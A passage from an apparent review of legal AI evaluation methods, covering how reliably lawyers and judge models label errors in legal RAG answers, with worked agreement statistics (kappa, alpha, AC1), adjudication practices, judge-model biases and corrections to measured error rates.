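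Dropping the disputed items takes less work but can distort the results. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, found that a detector can seem to perform badly when the reference set is incomplete. If the detector finds an error that the first annotators missed, that correct finding is scored as a mistake.

For Legal RAG Bench, the best first step would be to review the 111 of 600 answers that the judge marked wrong. A criminal lawyer could probably read them, with their passages, in a few days. The review should cover all six combinations and hide which models produced each answer, so that no system benefits from closer attention. It should also include a random sample of the answers marked correct, because an answer can match a faulty key and still be wrong.

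## How well do lawyers agree on the labels?

An expert can settle a disputed answer only if other experts would usually agree. To test this, researchers have two or more people label the same answers separately and count how often the labels match. The raw percentage of matches can mislead when errors are rare, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if they never flag the same answer.

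### Allowing for chance

Cohen's kappa compares two graders' agreement with the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of answers on which the lawyers agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did.

Suppose two graders check 100 answers for a rare error.

| | Second grader flags it | Second grader passes it |
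|---|---|---|
| First grader flags it | 2 | 3 |
| First grader passes it | 3 | 92 |

Two lawyers agree on 94 of 100 answers, and each flags 5 percent. By chance, they would both flag 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05) and both pass 90.25 percent (0.95 × 0.95). The agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) is therefore 0.905, and kappa is only (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

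α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here 6 percent. Dₑ is the disagreement expected from pooling all the labels and pairing them at random, here about 9.5 percent. Alpha is therefore also 0.37. Its advantage is that it can handle more than two graders, missing labels and numerical scales.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, Pₑ = 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of answers flagged, averaged across graders. The reasoning is that graders guess only on hard answers, and that a lopsided split of labels means few answers were hard. In the example, Pₑ is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.93.

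The gap between 0.37 and 0.93 arises because the graders agree on nearly all the sound answers, but each confirms only two of the other's five flags. That disagreement matters to a developer who plans to repair the flagged answers, but a buyer who wants only the error rate would get 5 percent from either grader. Publishing the four counts in the table would serve both better than any single coefficient.

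For *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), three legal analysts labelled the same 20 citations, ten from court opinions and ten from legal briefs, judging whether the cited page of a case supported the statement that cited it. Verma chose AC1 to measure agreement because kappa is unstable when one label dominates. On the briefs, the analysts were unanimous about eight citations, which gave an AC1 of 0.85 but a kappa of −0.07, slightly worse than chance. Those figures are possible only if 28 of the 30 labels were identical, with one analyst dissenting on each of two citations. A sample with only two instances of the rarer label can't show whether the analysts would agree on it, whichever coefficient is used. The court opinions are a better test because their labels were more mixed. The analysts were unanimous about nine of those ten citations, with an AC1 of 0.88.

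High agreement scores on ordered scales can also conceal disagreement. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators used five-point scales to rate what a model had written about court judgments. Gwet's AC2, which extends AC1 to ordered scales and gives partial credit for near misses, never fell below 0.93. Yet on one scale, the annotators gave the same rating only 64 percent of the time.

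### The 48 regraded answers

Magesh and colleagues had one of three graders label each answer. A fourth grader then relabelled a random sample of 48, spread across systems and question types. This grader hadn't seen the first labels or discussed the work with the others, and knew the method only from the written criteria. The fourth grader's outcome labels (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated) matched the originals for 41 of the 48 answers, or 85.4 percent, with a kappa of 0.77.

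This is good evidence that the written criteria work, because the fourth grader couldn't rely on an understanding the others had reached in conversation. But the sample is only 48 answers, so the 95 percent confidence interval for raw agreement is wide, from roughly 73 to 93 percent. A similar calculation puts kappa between about 0.6 and 0.9.

The three outcome labels also hide some disagreements. If one grader marked an answer incorrect and another marked it correct but misgrounded, both would have labeled it "hallucinated" and would count as agreeing. The sample included extra questions about citation format. The instructions fix the groundedness mark for these in advance, so the graders could disagree only about correctness.

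Seven mismatches in 48 answers is about 15 percent, nearly as large as the 16-point gap between the hallucination rates of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool. The gap could still be real, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in a rate. When Magesh and colleagues later rechecked every hallucination coding, the accuracy of Ask Practical Law AI rose only from 19 to 20 percent. The rates are probably more reliable than the label on any one answer.

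Neither the article nor its appendices give an agreement figure for the causes of hallucination. The published grading instructions cover correctness and groundedness but not causes. The regraded sample was also too small to test agreement on four overlapping causes. At the overall hallucination rate of 27 percent for all four systems, including GPT-4, its 48 answers would contain about 13 hallucinations.

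Disagreement between graders matters most for close comparisons. Poor retrieval contributed to about 16 of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and inapplicable authority to about 13, so another grader could reverse the order by labeling a few answers differently. The much larger difference in reasoning errors between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool would be more likely to remain.

### What graders in other studies had to decide

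Agreement figures from other legal studies are comparable only if the graders had similar decisions to make, and often they did not.

The closest match is *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025), which gave models practical problems set in Los Angeles, London or Sydney and asked them to summarise a relevant law. Two lawyers looked up the cited law and marked the summary as accurate, a minor hallucination or a major one. One answer counted as a minor hallucination because it correctly stated that California landlords must return a deposit within 21 days but cited the neighbouring subsection. The models were late-2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without retrieval.

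For *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, law students looked for nine types of error in plain-language explanations of Vietnamese statutes. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a passage from a French judgment applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it, which requires a reader to separate the court's legal reasoning from its account of the facts. For *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), students scored how well GPT-4 Turbo's simplified version of an insurance clause preserved the original's legal meaning.

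*Beyond Case Law* (2026) used one of the easier labeling tasks. Two of its authors marked answers correct or incorrect, with access to the official answer and the relevant documents.

| Study | Decision | Items labelled more than once | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Case Law* | Does the answer match the official one? | Not compared here | κ 0.88 |
| Magesh and colleagues | Accurate, incomplete or hallucinated? | 48 | κ 0.77 |
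| *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* | Which of nine errors are present? | 480 | κ 0.72 |
| Curran and colleagues | Accurate, minor or major hallucination? | 201 | κ 0.66 |
| Floro and colleagues | Does the court apply this article implicitly? | 1,015 | κ 0.33 |
| Beauchemin and colleagues | How well does the legal meaning survive, from 1 to 10? | 297 | α 0.10 |

Agreement was highest when graders had an official answer to compare against. *Beyond Case Law* describes its grading as reliable even without specialised legal expertise, because graders were given the answer and documents. A high kappa can therefore partly reflect how much of the grading the answer key had already decided.

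Agreement also depends on which items are labeled. Floro and colleagues kept only pairs of passages and articles that OpenAI's o3 model had marked as implicit citations, which removed most of the easy cases. On a control sample of 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, the same two annotators agreed on 98. Kappa for that sample is still 0, because one annotator answered "no" every time and the other did so 98 times.

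The Vietnamese figure is harder to interpret because an output could have several errors and the account of the labelling gives a single kappa, 0.72, for all nine error types. If that kappa pools all 4,320 yes-or-no decisions, nine for each output, and each student flagged about as many errors as the final count of 594, then each flagged about three-quarters of the errors the other did. Agreement on particular types could still be much better or worse.

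Beauchemin and colleagues' scoring method magnified small differences of opinion. The students first chose a bracket (accurate, imprecise or off-track), then subtracted one point from that bracket's maximum score for each error. Two students who found no specific errors but chose neighbouring brackets would differ by four or five points. All five students gave the same kind of judgement, but three tended to score generously and two strictly. Exact agreement was only 26 percent.

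Das and colleagues could not measure agreement between experts for ClaimRAG-LAW, because only one legal expert validated its 968 claims. The expert accepted 838 and marked only 31 of those as contradicted by the legal text. If a second expert considered ten of the 31 neutral, almost a third of the examples used to test software on contradictions would change their label.

None of these studies measured lawyers' agreement on Butler and Butler's three error labels. The closest figures suggest that lawyers can apply a broad hallucination label fairly consistently, but they provide little evidence of whether lawyers would agree on which errors are hallucinations and which are reasoning errors.

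### How much agreement is enough?

Researchers disagree about what counts as a good agreement score. Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, reported a kappa of 0.65 on whether Czech supreme court decisions were formalistic, meaning closely tied to legal rules and their wording. They called this "substantial agreement". *AIReg-Bench* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.651 among legal experts who assessed compliance with the EU's AI Act, and describes it as too low for strong conclusions.

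Koref and colleagues used a common convention under which a kappa above 0.60 counts as substantial agreement. Krippendorff's standard is stricter, requiring 0.800 for sufficient agreement and allowing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800. If those thresholds were applied to kappa, even the 0.77 reported by Magesh and colleagues would support only tentative conclusions.

A more useful test is to replace the first grader's labels with another grader's and see whether the conclusion changes. Graders who disagree moderately may still reach the same conclusion when two systems' error rates differ by 30 percentage points, but even graders who agree very well may not when the difference is only 3 points.

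### Why graders disagree

*From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) collects taxonomies of disagreement that separate annotator error and imprecise instructions from ambiguity in the text. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes another that includes missing information. For legal error labels, four sources of disagreement seem most important because they call for different remedies.

Graders sometimes disagree because one of them overlooked something. For example, a grader who stopped reading *Byrd v. State* before the court struck down the Missouri camping law would wrongly pass Lexis+ AI's answer about it. Such disagreements usually disappear once someone points out the missed sentence. Koref and colleagues found that their annotators rarely made clear mistakes and that most of their disagreements had good reasons on both sides.

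Vague guidelines produce disagreements that more careful reading won't fix. Magesh and colleagues' instructions require support for every "material" legal proposition, meaning one that is relevant and non-trivial. Two graders can notice the same uncited sentence and disagree about whether it is trivial. They can also disagree about whether an answer is partial or irrelevant. If asked whether California police must tell drivers why they have been pulled over, a system might say that officers generally must, without mentioning the state law. The instructions treat that answer as partially correct and a true statement about warrants for searching homes as irrelevant. An answer about traffic stops in general would fall between the two.

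Other disagreements reflect uncertainty in the law itself. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) traces some split decisions among judges to law that supports more than one outcome. In Magesh and colleagues' study, Lexis+ AI wrote that the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, had not definitively settled the test for causation in claims of retaliation over family or medical leave. The graders called this a hallucination because *Lapham v. Walgreen* was the latest controlling decision and the conflicting cases were older rulings from lower courts. Lawyers can disagree about whether a decision definitively settles a point, and a clearer definition of hallucination wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

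Finally, graders may lack the evidence needed to identify an error's cause, as with the tax case that Lexis+ AI applied to a bankruptcy question. Hiring more lawyers won't help, because they would all be guessing from the same output. They might even agree on the wrong cause, which would produce a high kappa. Giving graders the retrieved text would make the cause easier to identify.

Butler and Butler's tree avoids some of this problem because software can check whether the retriever returned the labelled passage. Graders can still disagree about correctness and groundedness, but they don't have to judge whether an error is one of retrieval or reasoning, because that depends on which passage was chosen when the benchmark was built.

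### Do models fail where experts disagree?

Floro and colleagues also tested models on their 1,015 pairs. Two annotators had labelled every pair, agreeing on 66.6 percent, and a third decided the other 339. The best combination of models had an accuracy of 77 percent. Two-thirds of its false positives, where it reported an implicit citation contrary to the final label, were on pairs the first two annotators had disagreed about. The false positives of all ten models in the main comparison were similarly concentrated on these pairs.

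The two-thirds figure partly reflects how common disputes were. Of the 565 pairs with a final label of "no", 314 (56 percent) had been disputed, so a model that made false positives at random would put more than half of them on disputed pairs. The actual false-positive rate was about 1.6 times as high on disputed pairs as on undisputed ones, a real but moderate difference.

The finding also covers only false positives. Disagreement between experts predicted those, but apparently not the models' errors in general. The published scores imply that the best combination made roughly 55 false positives and missed about 180 implicit citations. Only 25 disputed pairs had a final label of "yes", so around 150 of the misses were on pairs the first two annotators had agreed about. Disputed pairs make up a third of the benchmark but account for no more than about a quarter of the errors.

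Even the model's false alarms on disputed pairs are not clear failures. The third annotator answered "no" to each of those pairs, but one of the first two annotators, a legal expert who had read the same passage, had answered "yes", as the model did.

### Practices that help

Pilot rounds can expose vague instructions before they affect the results. Koref and colleagues refined their guidelines on more than 200 decisions, adding definitions, examples and flowcharts and merging some categories. At least two people then labeled each of the 272 decisions in the final dataset. Agreement (alpha) reached 0.94 to 0.95 for arguments that relied on case law but stayed at about 0.2 for arguments about practical consequences.

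They concluded that the remaining problem lay in the concepts, not the guidelines. A reader can see a citation to a case on the page, but has to infer an appeal to practical consequences from what the court wrote. Similarly, graders applying error labels will probably find it easier to agree that a cited case doesn't exist than that a system reasoned badly from a real one.

Written tie-break rules help when an answer fits two labels. Magesh and colleagues' instructions give misgrounded priority over ungrounded. They also cover a single citation placed after two statements. If the source supports both, the answer is grounded, but if it supports only the second and both are material, the answer is ungrounded. Such rules make labels more consistent without necessarily making them more informative. For example, an answer labeled misgrounded may also be missing a citation, but the label doesn't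 record that.

In blind double grading, two people label the same answer without seeing each other's work. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, seven Korean lawyers worked in two groups that couldn't communicate during the grading. They checked responses to 44 problems containing 300 legal issues. For each issue, they decided only whether the response had covered it and reached the right conclusion, and they didn't know how their marks would affect the final score. Narrow questions like these also show where graders disagree, which a single verdict on the whole response would hide.

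Grading everything twice is expensive, so many studies double-grade only a sample. Curran and colleagues double-graded 216 of 900 responses and used 201 of them to calculate kappa. A random sample works for common labels but may contain almost no examples of a rare error. Researchers can include extra answers that the first grader flagged and a random selection of those the grader passed, then weight the results to match the full set. They need the passed answers because checking only the flagged ones would never reveal an error the first grader missed.

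The three experts who validated *LexAgentHallu*'s grading independently labelled 2,391 checklist items and 1,395 decisions by the judge model. The checklists narrow each decision, which should make it easier for graders to agree, but graders who use the same faulty checklist will also make the same mistakes.

When graders still disagree, someone usually has to choose a final label. Koref and colleagues gave disputes about argument types to a specialist in legal argumentation, who had to pick one of the labels the original annotators had proposed. For the overall judgement on formalism, they used "forced agreement", in which the annotators discussed the dispute and justified a proposed solution before the specialist reviewed it. The written justifications can help improve the guidelines.

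Where the law is unsettled, keeping both labels is more honest than forcing graders to choose one. Koref and colleagues publish every annotator's original labels alongside the final ones. A legal benchmark could do the same and report its hallucination rate as a range. If one grader marked 12 of 100 answers as hallucinated and another marked 18, readers would learn more from a range of 12 to 18 percent than from a single figure of 15 percent.

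### What adjudication can hide

Adjudication can produce stricter labels than either original grader gave. In the French study, one annotator found an implicit citation in 50 percent of pairs and the other in 67 percent. The third annotator answered "no" to 92.6 percent of the disputed pairs, which brought the final share down to 44 percent. Someone who saw only the final dataset couldn't tell that both annotators who labelled every pair had found implicit citations more often.

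The third annotator also reviewed only the disputed pairs. The first two had both answered "yes" to 425 pairs, and those labels went into the benchmark without further review. The third annotator confirmed only 25 of the 339 disputed pairs, and might have rejected some of the agreed ones too. Mixing a random sample of agreed pairs in with the disputed ones, without marking which were which, would test for mistakes that both of the first two annotators made.

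In a group discussion, a confident or senior participant can also win over the others without having the better argument. The students in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* settled their differences in a session moderated by the lead researcher. The final total of 594 errors doesn't show how many only one student had originally found. Separate counts for agreed and disputed errors would let readers judge how much the comparison between models depends on that session.

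Averaging scores avoids the need for an adjudicator but can produce a score that reflects nobody's judgement. Beauchemin and colleagues averaged the five students' scores for legal meaning. If three students gave a clause 10 and two gave it 1, its average would be 6.4, which looks like mild imprecision. But three students would have found no legal errors, and the other two would have thought the clause misrepresented the law.

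## Can a language model apply the labels?

Lawyers can rarely grade every answer. Butler and Butler used a judge model to make two judgements on each of 600 answers. Judge models can probably make such yes-or-no comparisons well enough to estimate overall rates. Published tests give much less reason to trust them to identify the cause of an error or to find rare errors.

### What the judge model sees

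A judge model's prompt contains the question, the system's answer, the texts to compare the answer with and instructions for choosing a label. In Butler and Butler's code, those texts are the reference answer and the five retrieved passages, and the judge marks only correctness and groundedness.

The judge reaches each verdict by comparing two texts in the prompt, but to name a cause it has to work out what happened at every stage of the system and which fault mattered most. Leung and colleagues tried three ways of automating this with GPT-4o-mini and compared the results with their own labels.

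| Method | Same stage as the annotators | Same error type |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with all the evidence and all sixteen error types | 41.1% | 31.1% |
| A separate prompt for each stage, starting with splitting | 47.5% | 36.3% |
| Fixed rules and narrow questions, starting with the generator | 57.8% | 40.3% |

The single prompt did slightly worse than always answering "retrieval", which would have matched the annotators on 43 percent of the errors. The separate prompts didn't correctly identify any splitting errors. At that step the judge saw the document's passages but not how the system had used them. The fixed rules did best, probably because they reduced the diagnosis to small questions, such as whether a passage mentions a particular concept. But Leung and colleagues chose that design because it agreed best with their labels, so it may do worse on new errors.

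The software also assigned more of the 377 confirmed errors to the generator than the annotators did, 122 compared with 93. The annotators agreed with 62 of those 122 labels, so a developer who relied on them to decide when to fix the generator would be fixing the wrong part about half the time. The "retrieval" label was more reliable, since the annotators agreed with 85 of 127. Cohen's kappa for the four stages works out at about 0.41.

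Running the same prompt repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because it measures how consistent a judge is, and a consistent judge can still be wrong. Leung and colleagues asked for each error's type ten times and got the same answer every time for 388 of 832 errors. The most frequent answer matched the annotators' label only 40 percent of the time.

### The 99 percent figure

Butler and Butler report that an internal review found GPT-5.2 to be 99 percent accurate as a judge. They attribute this accuracy to a clear rubric and to questions with two unambiguous outcomes. They don't say how many answers were reviewed, who reviewed them, or how. If the reviewers found one mistake in 100 verdicts, the true error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5 percent.

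The figure should also be compared with a baseline. The judge marked 549 of the 600 answers as grounded. If those marks are right, a judge that called every answer grounded would be 91.5 percent accurate while detecting no hallucinations.

Even if the judge's true error rate is only 1 percent, its mistakes can distort the count for a small class of errors. If it wrongly fails 1 percent of the 95 good answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro with Kanon 2 Embedder, it adds about one false error. That retriever usually found the labelled passage, so the decision tree would probably label the false case a reasoning error. If only two or three answers really belong in that class, one false case makes it look a third to a half larger, while overall measured correctness falls by only one point.

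GPT-5.2 also wrote half of the answers it graded, and judge models may favour their own writing. Its marks show no obvious favouritism, because it gave Gemini 3.1 Pro higher averages for both correctness and groundedness, but the real gap could have been wider. The two generators were less than 2 points apart on correctness, so even a slight bias could matter. The example settings in Butler and Butler's code turn reasoning off when GPT-5.2 writes answers and set it to high when it grades them, which is a partial safeguard. Regrading the answers with another company's model would be a better check, and it requires changing one setting.

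Kim and Lee had the same conflict, because GPT-4o judged all twelve configurations and wrote the answers in six. They say that comparing each answer with the ministry's reply only partly reduces the risk of bias. They also guarded against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt. The judge compared each pair of texts twice, in opposite orders. An answer counted as correct if it passed both times, incorrect if it failed both times, and inconclusive otherwise.

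This removes verdicts that depend on the order of the texts, but not mistakes that the judge makes both times. It also makes a "correct" verdict harder to get than in a single pass, so Kim and Lee's low scores aren't directly comparable with those from studies that graded once.

Enguehard and colleagues used one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write answers and a later version to judge them. This is better than using the same version for both, but the two versions may still miss some of the same errors. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for comparing judge models on RAG answers with citations, for systems both in and outside law.

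### When the evidence isn't in the prompt

Magesh and colleagues graded by hand, and their definition of hallucination is a strong reason to do so. Their graders had to decide whether a cited source supported a statement and still applied. The text needed to decide that is often missing from both the answer and the retrieved passages.

A judge model would probably pass Lexis+ AI's answer about the Missouri camping law unless the prompt included the part of *Byrd v. State* that struck the law down. If a later court had overruled *Byrd*, the prompt would have to include that decision too.

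As Das and colleagues note, this kind of manual evaluation is costly. Magesh and colleagues had 808 answers to grade, from 202 questions put to four systems. A judge model that could search a complete, current legal database might do some of this grading, but it would itself be a legal RAG system and could miss a later decision for the same reasons as the systems it was grading.

### Checking legal claims

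Das and colleagues conducted the most informative test of automatic grading on legal claims. They ran RefChecker, Hu and colleagues' software for splitting and checking answers, with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and compared the output with one legal expert's labels for the claims in ClaimRAG-LAW.

RefChecker seems to be good at splitting answers into claims. Das and colleagues report that 98 percent of the claims it extracted from GDPR answers were valid, as were 98.7 percent of those from answers on Luxembourg's civil code. These percentages are based on 461 and 390 claims, but the dataset's statistics list 520 and 448, and Das and colleagues don't explain the difference. With the larger totals, the valid shares would be only 87 and 86 percent. Neither calculation counts claims that RefChecker failed to extract.

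The software then had to decide whether the retrieved text entailed each valid claim, contradicted it or did neither. Das and colleagues scored these decisions with F1, which combines precision and recall. For contradictions, precision is the share of flagged claims that really are contradicted, and recall is the share of contradicted claims that the software flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

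F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a judge can't get a good score by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious case.

| Expert's label | GDPR claims | F1 | Civil code claims | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 295 | 78.6% | 284 | 85.7% |
| Neutral | 151 | 70.1% | 77 | 57.5% |
| Contradicted | 7 | 4.4% | 24 | 28.1% |

The published precision and recall imply that RefChecker flagged 38 GDPR claims as contradicted, including only one of the seven genuine contradictions. On the civil code it flagged 33 claims, including 8 of the 24 genuine contradictions. Yet it gave the same label as the expert to about 72 percent of the GDPR claims and 75 percent of the civil code claims, so an overall accuracy score would have hidden most of this weakness.

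Seven contradictions are too few for a good estimate of recall, but the evidence on false alarms is stronger. RefChecker wrongly flagged 37 of the 446 GDPR claims that weren't contradicted, or about 8 percent. That rate would be tolerable if contradictions were common, but here false alarms outnumbered contradictions 37 to 7.

This is a serious problem for any severity score that treats contradictions as worse than missing support. If a neutral claim adds one point and a contradicted claim adds three, the expert's labels for the GDPR claims would total 172 points and the software's about 274.

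The strict hallucination rate in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* depends on the same kind of label. GPT-5 has a lower strict rate than GPT-4 with the E5 retriever on the GDPR because about 8 of its answers were flagged, compared with 17 of GPT-4's. If those flags were as unreliable as the ones on the labelled claims, most of the 25 flagged answers contained no contradiction, and GPT-5 may appear better only because fewer of its answers were flagged by mistake.

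A newer model would probably do much better than one from 2023. Testers could find out cheaply by giving it the same 838 claims.

### High agreement without finding the errors

Enguehard and colleagues compared their judge's tags for points in contract answers with tags from legal experts, who had tagged only 24 of 2,144 points as incorrect.

| Grader | Correct | Incorrect | Irrelevant | Missing | Agreement with the experts |
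|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal experts | 901 | 24 | 362 | 857 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 791 | 41 | 347 | 785 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku | 1,229 | 0 | 177 | 445 | 45% |
| Claude Haiku after training on experts' tags | 988 | 0 | 343 | 714 | 82% |

Training raised the agreement of Haiku, a much smaller model, above Sonnet's and gave it the best score in this table. But Haiku still didn't tag a single point as incorrect, so it is useless for finding false statements about a contract. Sonnet is more promising, although the totals don't show how many of its 41 "incorrect" tags matched the experts' 24.

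When three trained judges voted, agreement rose to 85 percent, but they tagged only one point as incorrect. Enguehard and colleagues then let any judge's "incorrect" tag override the others, and included two judges trained on extra examples of incorrect points. That panel tagged 20 points as incorrect, with almost the same agreement. If catching false statements matters most, a rule like this seems better than a simple majority.

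Enguehard and colleagues also compared the judge's whole-answer scores with the experts'. For correctness, the correlation was 0.26 on the company's own contract questions and 0.70 on a public set. When the same model scored correctness without splitting the answer, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.02, so splitting clearly helped. The 0.70 may be partly due to the 20 wrong or partly wrong answers that they added to the public set because the models had produced so few.

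One proposed use of the judge is to decide which answers lawyers can skip reviewing. On 150 of the public questions, 51 answers passed the threshold, and skipping them would save about 30 percent of the review time. Human reviewers gave these answers an average correctness of 0.96 out of 1. But more than 90 percent of answers are typically fully correct anyway, so 51 answers chosen at random might have scored about as well. Counting the wrong answers among those skipped would be a better test.

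Hou and colleagues built a detector for their three broad kinds of gap between a generated paragraph and a judge's. They report a best precision of 80 percent, from GPT-4o with 20 labelled examples, and a best F1 of 67 percent, from Mistral Nemo with 16. GPT-4o tended to miss gaps, while Mistral Nemo tended to report too many.

The test had only 20 texts, and all of them contained gaps, so it can't show how often the detector would flag a paragraph with none. Hou and colleagues also labelled the texts after running the detector, which could have influenced the labels if the annotators saw its predictions. They then used the detector to estimate that around 80 percent of paragraphs by GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B contained hallucinations. That estimate could easily be much too high or much too low.

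More recent work provides better material for testing judges. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) released 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences from practising lawyers on 30 real legal tasks in *JudgmentBench*. A tester could give a new judge model the same outputs and compare its choices with the lawyers'. Franzone, Noël and colleagues trained and tested open judge models with 0.5 billion to 27 billion parameters on legal answers in *Building Reward Models for Grounded Legal Reasoning*. A law firm could run models of that size on its own computers, which would help if the answers contained confidential client information.

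### Correcting a measured error rate

An imperfect judge can still produce a useful error rate if testers know how often it makes each kind of mistake. Sensitivity, which is another name for recall, is the share of bad answers that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. The corrected rate is

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

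Suppose a model judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity flags 10 percent of answers. The true rate is then (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 5.9 percent, so the measured rate is too high by more than two-thirds. Out of 1,000 answers, about 59 are bad, and the judge catches 53 of them. It also wrongly flags 47 of the 941 good answers, so almost half of its flags are false.

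Lawyers can supply the missing figures by grading a random sample of the answers the judge flagged and another of those it passed, ideally without seeing its verdicts. In the example, they would confirm about 53 percent of the flags and find errors in about 0.65 percent of the passed answers. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the answers gives 0.10 × 53 percent + 0.90 × 0.65 percent, or about 5.9 percent again.

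The correction requires checking answers that the model passed, which is tedious because nearly all of them are fine. Leung and colleagues checked by hand only the answers that GPT-4o had marked as wrong. If 2 percent of the 2,276 answers it passed were also wrong, GPT-4o would have missed about 45 errors.

The sample also has to be fairly large. If the specificity in the example were 97 percent instead of 95, the corrected rate would be 8.0 percent, and at 93 percent it would be 3.6 percent. Estimating specificity to within 2 points takes about 450 good answers, and many legal benchmarks have fewer questions than that.

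If the judge is very weak, no sample of a practical size would make the corrected rate reliable. On the GDPR claims, RefChecker's sensitivity for contradictions was 14 percent and its specificity 92 percent, so the formula's denominator is only about 0.06. Each extra percentage point of flagged claims would raise the corrected rate by about 17 points.

The correction also applies only to the rate. It can't identify which 47 of the 100 flagged answers are good, so a developer who wants to repair particular failures still needs someone to read the flagged answers. And it moves the rate towards what the lawyers in the sample would have said, including any mistakes they share.

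Testers should sample each system separately, because a judge may be more lenient with one generator than another. Lawyers who reviewed the Legal RAG Bench answer key could also measure the judge's accuracy if they recorded, for each disputed answer, whether the key or the judge was wrong.
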